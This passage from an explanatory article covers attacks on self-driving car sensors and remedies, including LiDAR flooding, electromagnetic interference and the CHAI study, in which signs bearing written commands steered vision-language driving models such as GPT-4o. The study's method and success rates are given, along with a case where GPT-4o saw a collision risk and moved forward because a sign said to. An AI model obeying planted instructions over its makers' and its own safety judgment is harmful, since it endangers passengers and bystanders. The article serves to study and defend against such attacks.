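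In an indoor test with a pedestrian 40 metres away, the flood destroyed every measurement without the new fingerprint and 27 percent with it. The check ran afterwards on two recorded scans made at different laser strengths, so the chip has yet to do this live. Stopping attackers who record and return the LiDAR's own pulses would need a separate defence. The design also needs a laser driver that can change a pulse's strength within microseconds, which conventional drivers cannot do, so no update can add it to a LiDAR already on the road.

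FMCW LiDAR sends a continuous beam of changing frequency and responds mainly to light that matches its own, but Nonaka and colleagues consider it too expensive for most cars. *PhantomLiDAR* (2024) describes an attack that uses electromagnetic interference to disrupt a LiDAR's electronics, without using light. The natural remedy is shielding.

### Driving models that take orders from signs

Some driving systems, so far mostly in research, choose the car's next action with a vision-language model, which processes pictures and text together. In one of them, DriveLM, the model answers a series of questions about pictures from six cameras and then picks an action such as braking or turning left. Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) attacked DriveLM in *CHAI* using signs with written commands.

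The researchers used one AI model to suggest short phrases, tested them on the driving model, and then searched for the colours that worked best. When the driving model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, the signs made it take the action the attacker wanted in 81.8 percent of tests on the pictures used to design them. The researchers also tried the signs on new pictures, and on small robot cars with another robot blocking the way. All rates in the table are per picture.

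| Test | Model | Wanted action without a sign | Wanted action with a sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| New road pictures | GPT-4o | 2.1 percent | 81.9 percent |
| New road pictures | InternVL2.5 | 33.1 percent | 51.3 percent |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | GPT-4o | 4.3 percent | 87.8 percent |
| Robot car, sign on the robot ahead | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 percent | 54.3 percent |
| Robot car, sign at the side | GPT-4o | 4.3 percent | 92.5 percent |
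| Robot car, sign at the side | InternVL2.5 | 17.4 percent | 42.1 percent |

On the road pictures, the effect on InternVL2.5 was only 18 percentage points, because the model often chose the unsafe action on its own. Both models are now old, and the researchers tested no production car, so the percentages are weak evidence about a driving model from late 2026.

GPT-4o's reasoning is more worrying than the rates. In the robot test, it read the sign, generated a warning that moving forward could cause a collision, and then told the robot to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe. Signs in Chinese and Spanish also worked, so bystanders may not understand a sign's instructions to the car.

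The cause is the way such a model takes in information. Its answer has the form

answer = L(V(picture), T(instructions))

where V and T turn the picture and the maker's instructions into the same kind of numbers, and the language model L processes them together. The maker can tell the model to ignore orders in pictures, but that is one more piece of text for the model to weigh against the sign. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending commands and users' data separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. A vision-language model has no such separation.

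A car cannot ignore text either, because it has to follow road signs, which are instructions from strangers. Burbano and colleagues point out that verifying who made a sign works only where everyone the car should obey is known, which is never true on a public street. Filtering out text would also remove a handwritten sign from a road worker directing traffic. They conclude that the system has to judge whether an instruction fits the situation.

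Conventional sign readers avoid much of this problem because they recognise only a fixed list of signs, which doesn't include a piece of cardboard with "proceed" written on it. A maker can get a similar effect with a vision-language model by limiting what text can change. For example, text could make the car slow down or stop, but never override a separate collision check that doesn't read text. The car would still stop for a false "stop", which is a nuisance in town and dangerous on a motorway.

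Unlike a lens, a planning system that receives the maker's instructions and a stranger's sign through the same channel is software, so the maker could replace it over the air, though it would first have to build and test a new system. Retraining the model to resist known signs would be quicker, but the instructions and signs would still share a channel.

### Computers with no room for the fix

Several of these fixes need more computing power than older cars have. For example, Tesla's 3 to 4 million Hardware 3 cars run a smaller version of Full Self-Driving than its newer cars do, so every fix has to work on both versions.

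One limit on the size of a model is memory bandwidth, the speed at which the computer can read stored data. The weights a model can read for each picture are at most

weights per picture = bandwidth / pictures per second

A computer that reads 60 gigabytes a second from memory and processes 30 pictures a second can use at most 2 gigabytes of weights per picture. With an eighth of the bandwidth, roughly the ratio of Hardware 3 to its successor, the limit is a quarter of a gigabyte. Chips keep some weights in their own fast memory, which raises the limit but doesn't remove it.

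Language models are affected more, because they read nearly all their weights for each word they produce. The version of InternVL2.5 in the CHAI tests has 8 billion weights, or 8 gigabytes at one byte each. The faster computer in this example would take about 1.3 seconds to produce a ten-word answer. The slower one would take almost 11 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels about 150 metres. An old computer is therefore unlikely to run a language model fast enough to judge whether a sign's instruction makes sense.

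Makers can save computing time by storing each weight with fewer digits, running a compute-heavy filter only when something looks wrong, or switching off a less important feature. But the experiments with camouflaged cars suggested that a smaller model may be harder to protect by retraining.

A new computer removes the limit if the car was designed to accept one. The replacement has to fit the same space, wiring, power supply and cooling, and in countries with type approval the maker may need approval for the change. Installing it also takes a workshop visit. If the part and labour cost 1,000 dollars per car, replacing 3 million computers would cost 3 billion dollars.

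### What new parts would stop

| Remedy | What it stops | Cost | Weak points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better optical filter | Infrared light that drivers cannot see | A cheap part, but a workshop visit and recalibration for each camera | Visible light, including the pulsing light and coloured lasers described above |
| Global shutter | Stripes from flashes and lasers | A new image sensor, usually more expensive and often worse in the dark | A strong flash still blinds the whole picture |
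| Sensor that captures all exposures at once | Pulsed light that corrupts merging | A new image sensor | Steady glare, and stripes if the shutter is still rolling |
| Random timing and coded LiDAR pulses | Chosen false points and much of the flooding | A new LiDAR for most older cars, and less range if the codes need more pulses | Very fast floods, returned pulses, interference with the electronics |
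| Extra sensors | Attacks that fool only one kind of sensor | Parts, calibration and computing time | Attacks on several sensors, and road signs that only a camera can read |
| Replaceable computer | Nothing directly, but it makes room for larger models and filters | A workshop visit, and possibly a new approval | Does not change what the sensors record |

Extra sensors cover the widest range of attacks, but they add less protection than their number suggests. A car with several LiDARs usually scans each area with only one of them, because they interfere with each other. Sato and colleagues therefore warn that an attacker may not need to fool them all. Khan and colleagues found that attackers can also exploit the software that combines the sensors. heise's *Study: How thermal cameras in autonomous vehicles can be tricked* reports that researchers fooled even an unusual sensor, the thermal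 camera, which records heat. The researchers urged several manufacturers to change their algorithms but did not expect to hear whether any had, so a carmaker that buys such a camera would have to test it itself.

The right choice also depends on whether a person is supervising the car. If so, a better filter and a warning to the driver may be enough. A robotaxi needs more, but its operator can fit a new LiDAR at the depot.

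For privately owned cars, new parts mostly arrive with new models. If cars last 15 years and a maker starts fitting a better sensor today, about two thirds of its cars on the road will still have the old one in five years. The maker can shorten the wait for later fixes by choosing parts that software can adjust, such as a LiDAR whose pulse codes are set in firmware or a camera that outputs its exposures separately. When an attacker finds a way around the LiDAR's codes, the maker can send new ones over the air.
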